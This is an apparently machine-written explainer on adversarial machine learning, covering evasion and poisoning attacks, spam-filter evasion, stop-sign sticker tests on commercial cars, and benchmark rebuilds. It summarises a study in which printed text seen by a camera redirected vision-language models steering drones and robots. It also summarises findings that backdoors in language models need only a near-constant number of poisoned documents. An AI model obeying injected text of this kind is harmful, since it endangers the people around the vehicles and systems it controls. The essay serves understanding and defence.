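# Why machine learning models are brittle despite strong benchmark scores, and why small amounts of poisoned data often do them little harm

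## Average accuracy, worst-case inputs and corrupted training data

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how machine learning models behave when somebody tries to make them fail. An attacker can change the inputs to a trained model, which is called evasion, or change or add to its training data, which is called poisoning. Research on both predates today's large neural networks. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), researchers had shown how to evade simple spam filters by 2004, and the first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms.

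Neural networks with excellent test scores fail under evasion about as badly as a model can. Yet the same kind of network often keeps almost the same test score when a modest amount of its training data is bad. Explaining this difference requires defining a few terms, starting with "test score."

### Training and test scores

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, its parameters. An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of brightness values, $x$, and puts out a label; the parameters, written together as $\theta$, determine which label. At the start they hold random numbers and the labels are worthless. Training improves them with examples, pictures $x_i$ that come with a correct label $y_i$. A loss function $\ell$ turns each answer into a number, near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one, and the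 training program averages it over all $n$ examples:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Gradient descent is the procedure that brings this average down. For every parameter it computes a slope, meaning how fast $L$ would rise if that parameter grew a little, and then moves all the parameters a small step against their slopes:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

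Here $\eta$ is the step size. In practice the program estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples and repeats the step many thousands of times. Language models learn the same way, except that $x$ is a stretch of text and $y$ is the next word or word fragment.

A low training loss does not show much by itself, because a big network can memorise its examples. Model builders therefore set some examples aside before training and count how many of those the finished model gets right. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this division into training and test data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. A benchmark is a shared test set on which builders compete.

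The resulting score is a precise measure of average accuracy. If a model's true accuracy is 95%, its score on 10,000 new images will usually be within half a percentage point of that, provided the images come from the same source as the training images. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) states the underlying assumption that all training and test inputs are drawn independently from one probability distribution. This assumption often fails for harmless reasons. For example, a model trained on carefully composed photographs does worse on phone snapshots. An attacker makes the assumption fail deliberately by choosing the inputs.

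### What an average leaves out

Take a model with a 1% error rate and an attacker who knows nothing about it and simply submits 100 unrelated inputs. The chance that the model gets all of them right is $0.99^{100}$, about 37%, so the chance of at least one error is about 63%. (The inputs do have to be unrelated. A hundred rewordings of one message are not a hundred independent tries, since a filter that catches one of them may catch the rest for the same reason.)

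Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the general form of this sum. If query $i$ produces some unwanted behaviour with probability $p_i$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ queries is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Test sets can miss rare faults because they hold only hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 queries has a 99% chance of not appearing in a 1,000-query test, but it will occur about 10,000 times in every billion queries.

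Even a large number of random tests can miss very rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) compares a system that fails once in a billion with one that never fails, and notes that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of telling them apart. Extrapolation partly overcomes this problem. Jones and colleagues predicted the risk at 90,000 queries from 900, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. However, the misuse forecasts assumed that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers, which is mostly what serious attackers do. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists several newer methods for estimating rare failures.

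Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss. An attacker with access to those parameters can instead hold them fixed and adjust an image's pixels to increase the loss. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, includes an ordinary network that correctly labels 94.78% of the test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. When attack software may shift every pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, the network's accuracy falls to 0.0%. The network mislabels about one in nineteen test images drawn at random, but the attack found a change within that limit that caused an error on every image the network had labelled correctly.

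### Threat models and perturbation budgets

No model can withstand an attacker who can do anything. For example, if an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, the model will correctly answer "dog". Any claim about robustness therefore needs a threat model, which Carlini and colleagues describe as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An attacker may want any wrong answer or one in particular. NIST calls attackers white-box if they have full knowledge of the system, black-box if they can at most send inputs and read the outputs, and gray-box if they fall in between. Most researchers test against white-box attackers, even though few real attackers have that much access. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that full knowledge permits the strongest attacks and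 so gives the most accurate measure of a defence. A defence that relies on its design staying secret fails if the design leaks.

Capability is the hardest of these to define. For images, researchers usually set a perturbation budget, a limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of the difference between the original input $x$ and the changed input $x'$, as measured by a norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line length, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the usual budgets of 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ or 0.5 in $\ell_2$ for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ for the larger photographs in ImageNet. Budgets in different norms are not interchangeable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing every one by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.7, more than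 three times the $\ell_2$ budget.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that such norm budgets have little to do with real attackers. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past an automated copyright detector, and can crop the picture, add a border or film a television screen. These changes are huge by any norm and obvious to viewers, who don't mind because they want to see the fight. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them because they are exact, which lets different groups test the same claim, and because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. However, a good result under a norm budget is little evidence that a model would withstand an attacker like the streamer.

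Results also do not carry over from one threat model to another. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates across different attackers or goals, because the percentages measure different risks.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

With a budget fixed, the two quantities that matter most for evasion differ by one condition. Let $D$ be the source of ordinary inputs and their correct labels, and $f$ the trained model:

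$$\text{clean accuracy}=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x)=y\big]$$

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x')=y\ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon\big]$$

The perturbation budget always allows the input to stay unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, and the two are equal at $\varepsilon=0$. Robust accuracy is still an average over ordinary inputs, as Zhao (2026) notes about the corresponding formula for the loss in *From Approximation to Emergence*. The worst case is taken separately around each input. A model with 70% robust accuracy classifies 70% of test images correctly under every allowed perturbation and misclassifies each of the others under at least one.

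Researchers measure clean accuracy by counting a model's correct predictions on a test set. Robust accuracy is much harder to measure because the model must be correct for every $x'$, and even a small picture has far too many permitted changes to check them all. Researchers instead run an attack and count an input as robust if the attack finds no error. Because the attack may miss errors, measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure, and a stronger attack could lower it.

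Entries on RobustBench show how far a model's measured accuracy can fall when it is tested with further attacks. One defence scored 71.28% under the leaderboard's standard set of attacks and 64.20% after someone tried adversarial examples computed on a related model. Another fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The model currently ranked second fell less, from 75.28% to 73.10%, but this put it behind a model with 73.71%.

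Attacks give an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and a mathematical proof that no permitted change alters the answer gives a lower bound. For one small network on the leaderboard, the upper bound is 32.64% and the lower bound is 32.24%. Its clean accuracy is 44.73%, so it mislabels more than half of ordinary pictures. The large networks near the top have no such proven lower bound on the leaderboard. Bunzel reports average accuracies of 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust across 98 models built to resist attack on CIFAR-10, but each model's robust figure is only an upper bound.

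### Poisoning: aims, rates and counts

A poisoner acts before or during training and usually controls only part of the data. What the attack can achieve depends heavily on the poisoner's aim.

In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model worse on everything. NIST classes this as an availability attack, and the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) calls it untargeted. In a toy example from another survey, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a classifier separates stop signs from speed-limit signs with a straight line. The attacker adds training points that rotate the line until ordinary stop signs fall on the wrong side.

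Targeted poisoning tries to change the answer on a few chosen inputs. Someone who wants one malicious program to get past a virus scanner might add several near-copies of it to the scanner's training data with the label "harmless". The scanner treats other files as before.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Suppose an attacker adds photographs of various people wearing the same distinctive sunglasses to a face-recognition system's training data, all labelled with the office manager's name. The system learns to connect the glasses with the name, so it identifies anyone wearing them as the manager but otherwise works normally. The attacker needs access to both the training data and the input that carries the trigger.

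Of these attacks, only indiscriminate poisoning lowers accuracy on clean test data, so routine monitoring usually catches it, according to NIST. A successful backdoor can leave the test score unchanged, so a good score does not show that the training data were clean.

Poisoned data can be measured by its count or by its rate, meaning its share of the dataset. If an attacker gets 300 documents into a collection of one million, the count is 300 and the rate is 0.03%. If the developer then expands the collection to 40 million documents and the attacker adds none, the count stays at 300 but the rate falls to 0.00075%, and restoring it would take 12,000 poisoned documents. Collecting more data is therefore a defence if an attack's success depends on the rate, but if success depends on the count, more data gives no protection and may give the attacker more places to plant the 300 documents. For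 backdoors in language models, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that success depends on the count, because the number of documents needed stayed almost the same while the training data grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Rates need some care in reading. Zhao writes the poisoned data source as

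$$P_{\text{obs}}=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q$$

where $P$ is the clean source, $Q$ is whatever the attacker supplies, and $\varepsilon$, which here has nothing to do with the perturbation budget, is the poison's share of the total. Other work divides by the clean data alone. For 300 documents in a million the choice makes no visible difference, but 50 poisoned examples beside 100 clean ones come to 33% by one convention and 50% by the other. The word "small" is no safer. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* applies it to anything up to 10% of the training set, which in the million-document collection would be 100,000 documents.

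### The puzzle

A slight change to an input can make a model's answer wrong, but a model trained on slightly altered data is often nearly as accurate as before.

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) reports that existing attacks with access only to the training data are weak and often fail on deep networks. The contrast with attacks on test inputs arises partly because the two are measured differently. An attacker who alters test images can choose the worst change for each one separately, while an indiscriminate poisoner must choose one set of changes in advance that causes errors across thousands of images. *MetaPoison* (2020) tested the same poisoning method in both indiscriminate and targeted attacks. The method added a few percentage points of error when aimed at all inputs, but reached double-digit success rates when aimed at a handful of chosen images. The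 paper attributes this difference to the fact that each additional image the attacker wants misclassified puts another constraint on the same poison.

Averaging cannot fully explain why small amounts of poison often do little harm, because a few extreme values can shift an average. Adding one value of 1,000 to 99 zeros raises the mean to 10 but leaves the median at zero. Gradient descent minimises the average loss over all training examples, so one might expect 1% of well-chosen poison to do a network serious harm. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) examines how an attacker who controls 1% of the training data could raise test error by ten percentage points. Attacks that achieve this are known for simple models, but attempts on large networks have mostly fallen short, and there is no agreed explanation of why.

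## Spam filters and traffic signs: evidence from systems in use

For more than twenty years, spam filters have faced opponents who earn money when a message reaches an inbox. Spammers can try again at almost no cost, and they can change a message as much as they like as long as the reader still understands the offer. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) points out that research on evading these filters began about ten years before researchers showed that imperceptible changes to photographs could fool deep networks.

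### Good words

The filters of that period were simple enough to work through by hand. The most popular kind, naive Bayes, compares how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and adds up the results for the words $w_1,\dots,w_n$ of a message:

$$\text{score}=\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(w_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(w_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

Words more common in spam raise a message's score, and words more common in legitimate mail lower it. The filter blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold.

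Suppose a filter blocks any message that scores above 0, and a message offering cheap pills scores +6. The spammer wants to keep the offer as it is, so they add words typical of office mail, each worth −0.8. Seven of them bring the score down to +0.4, and the filter still blocks the message. An eighth brings it to −0.4, and the message gets through. The filter's clean accuracy could still be excellent, because undisguised spam rarely contains those eight words.

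*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats this contest as a game in which both sides incur penalties. The simulated spammer lost one point for each added word and gained 20 for each message delivered, so it could add up to 20 words per message without a net loss. The mail came from a linguistics mailing list and included 481 spam messages. A naive Bayes filter missed 94 of these in their original form and all 481 after the spammer added words.

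The group then built a second filter that checks whether a message could be the easiest disguise for something the plain filter would have blocked, and raises its estimate of spam accordingly. This filter missed 93 of the 481 disguised messages and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer swapped words for synonyms, it missed 164, compared with 408 for the plain filter. These results are good, but they depend on the generous assumption that the filter's designer knows how hard each change is for the spammer and that the spammer knows the filter.

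Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter play repeated rounds. In the version where the spammer added words, their strategies never stabilized. Words that helped the spammer in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer stopped using them, and a round later they were useful again.

A real spammer has to discover which words will help a message get past the filter. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words had to be added to messages to get half of the blocked spam through. They tested filters that they had trained on 500,000 messages labelled by volunteers at Hotmail, Microsoft's mail service. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, because so much spam already contained random words that the filters had learned to associate them with spam. Words that were common in news reports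 or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better. With the best such list, an attacker who had never sent the filter a test message needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but is trained by fitting them all together to predict the labels.

An attacker with an account behind the filter can do better by sending test messages. The attacker finds a message that the filter only just blocks, adds candidate words to it one at a time, and records each word that makes the filter accept the message. After roughly 3,000 to 4,000 test messages, the attacker needed 59 words against naive Bayes and 20 against maximum entropy. A more thorough search, with more than 60,000 test messages, reduced these numbers to 29 and 9.

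The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary mail but easier for an attacker with an account to fool, so anyone choosing by test score would have picked the more vulnerable filter. It missed 31% less spam at the same rate of false alarms, but it gave a few words very large weights. Its strongest good word moved a typical blocked message 63% of the way to the threshold, compared with 13% for naive Bayes, so an attacker who found such words needed few of them. When Lowd and Meek retrained the filter to keep its weights smaller, attacks needed 60 to 100% more words, but it was still easier to fool than naive Bayes.

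Retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. Before retraining, adding up to 100 good words to each spam message cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 87% for the naive Bayes filter, depending on the word list, and by more than 99% for the maximum entropy filter. They then added 5,000 newer messages to the training data, in which the spam was disguised with good words, and gave the new messages extra weight. Both filters went back to blocking about as much spam as before the attack. Retraining works only while spammers keep using words that the filter has already been trained on. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that filters can be retrained faster than spammers can find new word lists.

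Biggio and Roli recount that in 2005 spammers began putting their message inside an attached picture, where a text filter could not read it. Mail companies responded by recognising known pictures and extracting the text from new ones. Spammers then covered the pictures with random noise, much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out spam programs, and the defenders turned to classifiers that used the visual features of the image. The spammers' changes were all too large to fit within a perturbation budget of 8/255.

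### Poisoning SpamBayes

A spam filter that retrains on incoming mail accepts training data from anyone who can send a message. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* how an attacker could use this against SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that the attacker could write the body of a message but could not choose its label. Every poisoned message therefore entered the training data correctly labeled as spam.

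The attack consisted of sending messages that contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a raw score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam):

$$\text{raw score}(w)=\frac{s_w}{s_w+h_w}$$

Here $s_w$ is the share of the spam messages in training that contain the word, and $h_w$ is the same share for legitimate messages. In a training set with 5,000 messages of each kind, a word that appears in 50 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages has a score of 0.09, a strong sign of legitimate mail. If 101 poisoned messages all contain the word, its score rises to about 0.68, which is mild evidence of spam. A word found in 2,000 legitimate messages and 200 spam messages also starts at 0.09, but the same poison raises its score only to 0.13. So the attack does most of its damage through less common words, for which 101 extra appearances are a lot.

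Nelson and colleagues trained the spam filter SpamBayes on 10,000 clean messages and 101 poisoned ones, a poison rate of 1%. When the poisoned messages contained a list of 90,000 words from Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail as spam or "unsure". Half of the test messages were legitimate, so these mistakes alone give an error rate of about 18% over the whole test set. Poisoning 1% of the data was easily enough to cause the kind of general damage to SpamBayes that attackers have mostly failed to inflict on large neural networks.

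The 1% poisoning rate is somewhat misleading because the poisoned messages were very long. Nelson and colleagues note that 204 of them held 6.4 times as many words as the entire clean dataset. By the same proportion, the 101 messages that made up the 1% held about three times as many words as the clean dataset, or roughly three quarters of the words in the combined data. SpamBayes learns from words, so the poison made up a large share of its training data despite the low message count. Comparisons between spam filters and image classifiers should allow for this difference in units.

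The same study tested targeted poisoning. For example, a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid could send the customer spam containing the rival's name, its products and other words likely to be in the bid. When the attacker guessed half of the target message's words correctly and 100 such spam messages were in a mailbox of 5,000, the filter misclassified the target message 32% of the time.

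One defence caught every message of the dictionary attack but failed against the targeted attack. It trained a small filter with and without each incoming message and counted how many more of 50 test messages the filter misclassified when the message was included. Adding a dictionary-attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while adding ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple cut-off separated the two. The defence failed against the targeted attack because that poison was aimed at one future message, which was not in the test set.

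### What mail providers report

Today's filters are far more elaborate than SpamBayes. Google states in *Email that keeps your private information safe*, a page about its mail service Gmail, that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. (Phishing messages imitate a trusted sender to steal passwords or money.) It also states that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, or about 14 billion a day. If one in a thousand got through, about 14 million would still arrive each day.

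Percentages like these are hard to interpret. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* (2024) reports that a new language model, trained on spam and phishing, blocked 20% more spam than before. This figure and the 99.9% block rate probably refer to different sets of messages. If they referred to the same set, and the total amount of spam had stayed the same, the old filter would have blocked only about 83% of it. The same post reports that in the first month of the holiday season, users complained of 35% fewer scams than a year earlier. This is better evidence in one respect, because it comes from messages that got past the filter, but it leaves out scams that recipients did not recognise or did not report.

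Microsoft's figures also leave out attacks that nothing identifies. The company reports screening 5 billion emails a day (*Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks*, 2025). It detected about 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026 and about 7.6 billion in the second (*Email threat landscape*, 2026). Microsoft attributes the recent trends partly to operations against phishing networks. That may well be right, but detections would also fall if more attacks escaped detection. Microsoft (2026) also compared its own product with competitors' and found that it missed 59% fewer serious threats between February and April than the closest rival among email gateways, but a missed threat is counted only if something identifies it after delivery.

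Good-word attacks survive in a new form. Attackers now put harmless text into an email's code and style it so that the spam filter processes it but the mail program doesn't display it. *Too salty to handle*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, describes the widespread use of this "hidden text salting" in malicious email. In one of its cases, also reported in TechRadar's *Hidden text "salting" is letting hackers craft devious email attacks*, hidden French words got a message past a Microsoft spam filter. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) describes more than a million phishing emails of this kind, sent since April under the names of shops.

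Barracuda sells email security, so it has a reason to stress the threat, and its sample of a million emails includes only ones it caught. But it points out that language models can easily write endless varieties of innocent filler. Lowd and Meek's remedy of retraining the filter helps less if next week's messages do not repeat last week's good words. Barracuda recommends a filter that ignores any text the reader cannot see, which would leave spammers nowhere to hide the filler.

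### Stickers on stop signs

An attacker has less freedom with traffic signs than with email. A pattern printed on a sign has to work from many distances and angles and in any light, and the attacker usually cannot inspect the car's software. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues published one of the best-known attempts, RP2, which computes a pattern of stickers for a traffic sign. The computation resembles the pixel-adjusting attack on CIFAR-10 photographs, but the pattern must still work after it is printed and photographed.

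Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, give RP2's original success rate as 63.5% against the model its stickers were designed for and 18.9% against other models. They also rebuilt the attack, printed it and tested it outdoors on a stop sign, using a sign-detection model whose details they knew. The stickers worked better from farther away, hiding the sign from the model in every frame taken from 25 to 30 metres, 65% of frames from 15 to 20 metres and 10% from 5 to 10 metres.

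Most earlier studies had tested only research models like this one. Wang and colleagues wanted to test cars that people can buy, so they borrowed or rented four from 2023 and 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they name five candidates, one of which is a decoy: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Of the four cars tested, one could recognise only stop signs, two only speed limit signs, and one both.

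Wang and colleagues tested RP2 and two other attacks, SIB and FTE. These were the three published methods for hiding signs that had worked in the physical world on models other than the ones they were designed for. No code was available, so the team reconstructed all three with advice from the original researchers. They computed each pattern on two publicly available detection models and hoped it would also fool the cars' unknown software. Three attacks, two models and five combinations of car and sign gave 30 tests. They drove each car towards the sign at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park, on sunny afternoons, and repeated every test three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

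The cars recognised every unaltered sign. Of the 30 attacks, 28 failed all three times and two succeeded all three times, a success rate of 6.67%. The average in the original papers was 51.6% for transfer to unfamiliar models. Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from the same car, the one that could also read speed limits. FTE, which had the best record in the original papers, including a success against a commercial car, failed all ten of its tests.

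Three runs per test is a small number, but the results were consistent, and two reliable successes are enough to show that a sticker can disable sign recognition in a car on sale. The low average is harder to generalise. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but they count all the cars sold by the five brands, although they tested one model each from four of them. Different models from one manufacturer may use different software.

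### Cars that remember signs

The low success rate may be partly due to something outside the neural network. Wang and colleagues stopped each car in front of a sign for one to three seconds, then hid the sign and waited for up to a minute. When they drove the cars past the sign's location, three of the four behaved as though it were still there. Ordinary object tracking would have dropped the sign after about three seconds. The researchers call this spatial memorization, meaning that the car stores a sign and its location until it has passed that spot.

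Memory makes it hard to hide a sign, because one clear view at any point on the approach is enough for the car to store it. Suppose a camera takes 50 frames and a sticker hides the sign in each with probability 95%. If the frames were independent, the chance of hiding it in all 50 would be

$$0.95^{50}\approx 0.08$$

The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that does not exist. If a fake fools the camera in only 5% of frames, the chance that it succeeds at least once is

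$$1-(1-0.05)^{50}\approx 0.92$$

An attack that works on 95% of frames therefore fails about 92% of the time, and one that fails on 95% of frames works about 92% of the time.

Real frames are not independent, because two pictures taken a twentieth of a second apart are almost identical, and a sticker that fools the model in one will probably fool it in the next. If the 50 frames were equivalent to only five independent views, the hiding attack would succeed 77% of the time and the fake sign 23%. A car may also need to detect a sign in several frames before storing it.

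Wang and colleagues deal with this by dividing the approach into stretches instead of frames. Let $d$ be the distance from which the model can normally detect the sign, $v$ the car's speed and $t$ the time it needs to store a sign, so that the car has about $d/(vt)$ chances to do so. If researchers have measured the success rate $f_i$ of a hiding attack in each of $n$ equal distance bands, the estimated chance that the whole attack succeeds is

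$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

For a fake sign, with $g_i$ as the success rate in each band, it is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-g_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

The first formula, applied to RP2's results over six five-metre bands, gives the attack a success rate of about 15% against a car that travels at 30 mph and needs a full second to store a sign. The rate falls to about 2% if the car needs only half a second. Wang and colleagues averaged over three common speeds and a range of storage times and got 6.6%. By the usual measure, the average share of frames in which the attack worked, the rate was 56.8%.

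| Attack | Transfer to other models, original papers | Car tests in which it worked | Average success per frame, known model | Estimated success with memory, known model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

When Wang and colleagues tested the attacks on six research models that the attacks were not designed for, the average success rate per frame was 39.1%. Accounting for spatial memorization reduced it to 12.6%, much closer to the 6.67% seen in the cars. This fits their explanation, but the results for individual cars fit it less well. The only car without spatial memorization resisted every attack, and the one that two attacks fooled had it. Differences between the cars' detection models must matter at least as much as memorization, but outsiders cannot examine those models.

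SIB also has a version that makes a fake sign appear. With memory taken into account, its estimated success rate was 87.6% on a known model and 64.2% on unfamiliar ones, based on tests on research models. The road tests covered only attacks that hide signs, so the low success rate in the cars does not mean that fake signs would fail too.

### Printed text and vision-language models

Some experimental robots and driving systems now use vision-language models, which take in pictures and written instructions and answer in words. Such a model can read a sign that nobody designed it to recognise, and it may also follow the instructions on it. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether printed text in view of the camera could change what a driving system or drone does. Their attacker could not see inside the model but knew its task and standing instructions and could send it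 test images. A search program varied the wording and appearance of the text until it worked across a set of images. Anyone standing nearby could read the resulting text, unlike an imperceptible change in pixel values.

The tests covered OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller open model InternVL2.5, neither of which is current. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The image tests used pictures the search program had not seen.

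| Test | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, attack | InternVL, no attack | InternVL, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images: driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Images: drone choosing a landing site | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Images: drone identifying a vehicle | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Real robot, text on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Real robot, text beside the obstacle | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

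In the driving test, InternVL gave the attacker's preferred answer a third of the time even without an attack, so the printed text added only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o almost never made these mistakes without an attack, but made them most of the time under attack. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was easier to mislead because it is better at reading text in pictures. With only two models to compare, this is a guess, but if it is right, a useful ability created the weakness.

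In a separate flight simulation, where the model's choices steered a drone, the drone landed on the safer of two roofs in every run without an attack and on the dangerous one in 92% of runs with an attack. The test on a real vehicle used a small robot in a laboratory, with a second robot blocking its way. Burbano and colleagues took photographs with the first robot's camera under different lighting and from different positions, and scored the command that the model gave for each. GPT-4o sometimes wrote in its reasoning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still gave the command to proceed. The study did not test cars on public roads, and a commercial vehicle might have other sensors or an emergency brake that would override such a command.

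### Attacks that nobody reports

Spam provides better evidence than traffic signs that people will exploit these weaknesses for profit. Researchers described good-word attacks in 2004 and 2005 because spammers were already using them, and criminals still pay for the same idea today. All the vehicle attacks described here took place in tests. Wang and colleagues call missed stop signs, speeding and sudden braking potential hazards, and their own cars were moving at 5 mph on an empty roof. It is also less clear who would gain from attacking vehicles this way. Someone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can cover or remove it, which also affects human drivers.

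Tests of a whole system can show that it is more or less vulnerable than laboratory tests of its model suggest. Because a car remembers the signs it has detected, it is protected against stickers that fool its detection model in most frames, but it is also vulnerable to fake signs that rarely fool the model. In email, hidden text exploits the difference between the code that the filter processes and the message on the screen. Measuring only the classifier's robust accuracy would miss both the effect of the car's memory and the gap that hidden text exploits.

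The absence of reported attacks on traffic signs is much weaker evidence, because attacks could go unnoticed. A mail provider learns about some of its misses from users who complain, but a driver who relies on the car to display a stop sign may never know there was one. Most people would take a few stickers on a stop sign for vandalism. To uncover an attack after a crash, an investigator would have to suspect the stickers, keep the sign and find out what the car's software had detected.

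## What happens when benchmarks are rebuilt or reworded

Models also fail when nobody is attacking them. A new set of photographs, an X-ray from another hospital or an extra sentence in a maths problem can lower a high score. These failures can be harder to interpret than successful attacks, because the new test may be more difficult than the old one, or the model may have seen the old questions during training.

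### ImageNet and CIFAR-10, rebuilt

By 2019 researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same two test sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether classifiers would score as well on new images. They collected 10,000 new test images for ImageNet from the photo site Flickr and 2,000 for CIFAR-10 from the Tiny Images collection, using the same sources and the same steps for finding, labelling and selecting images as the original test sets.

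Every model was less accurate on the new test images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. The best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, but its error rate nearly tripled.

To find the cause, the group split each model's fall into three parts. Let $A_S$ and $A_{S'}$ be its accuracy on the old and new test sets, and $A_D$ and $A_{D'}$ its accuracy on an unlimited supply of images from the old and new sources:

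$$A_S-A_{S'}=(A_S-A_D)+(A_D-A_{D'})+(A_{D'}-A_{S'})$$

The first part is the advantage a model gets from years of tuning on the old test images. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two sources, and the third is luck in the choice of new images. With 10,000 images, luck accounts for about one point at most. Separating the first two takes more than one model. If tuning had inflated the old scores, newer models should have fallen further than older ones, because they had more tuning behind them. In fact the more accurate models, which were mostly newer, fell less. On ImageNet the scores lay close to a straight line:

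$$\text{new accuracy}\approx 1.11\times\text{old accuracy}-20.2\%$$

On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. The ranking of the models barely changed either.

Recht and colleagues concluded that their images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, models scored almost the same as they had on the original ImageNet test set. This suggests that tuning to the original test set was not the main cause of the drop. It also means that a small difference in how people selected photographs, under the same written instructions, lowered accuracy by about as much as the field had gained in five years.

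### Blur, noise and weather

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) added noise, blur and weather effects such as fog and snow to existing ImageNet photographs. The resulting test, ImageNet-C, applies the same corruptions for every model rather than searching for the change that would hurt a particular model most.

"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" compared image classifiers, from AlexNet (2012) to the much more accurate ResNet, on pictures damaged by effects such as noise and blur. The newer networks got more of the damaged pictures right, but mainly because they were better at classifying pictures in general. They lost about as much accuracy to the damage as the older networks did. A defence against adversarial examples still helped a good deal with ordinary damage,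 even though attackers had already beaten it.

ImageNet-C covers only some of what can go wrong with a photograph. It has three kinds of noise and four of blur, but no rotated, shifted or partly hidden objects, as *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out.

### An X-ray model that recognised the hospital

A model can also score well for the wrong reason, by learning a rule that works on the benchmark but fails wherever the rule's cue no longer goes with the right answer. Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularised the name "shortcut learning" for this in 2020.

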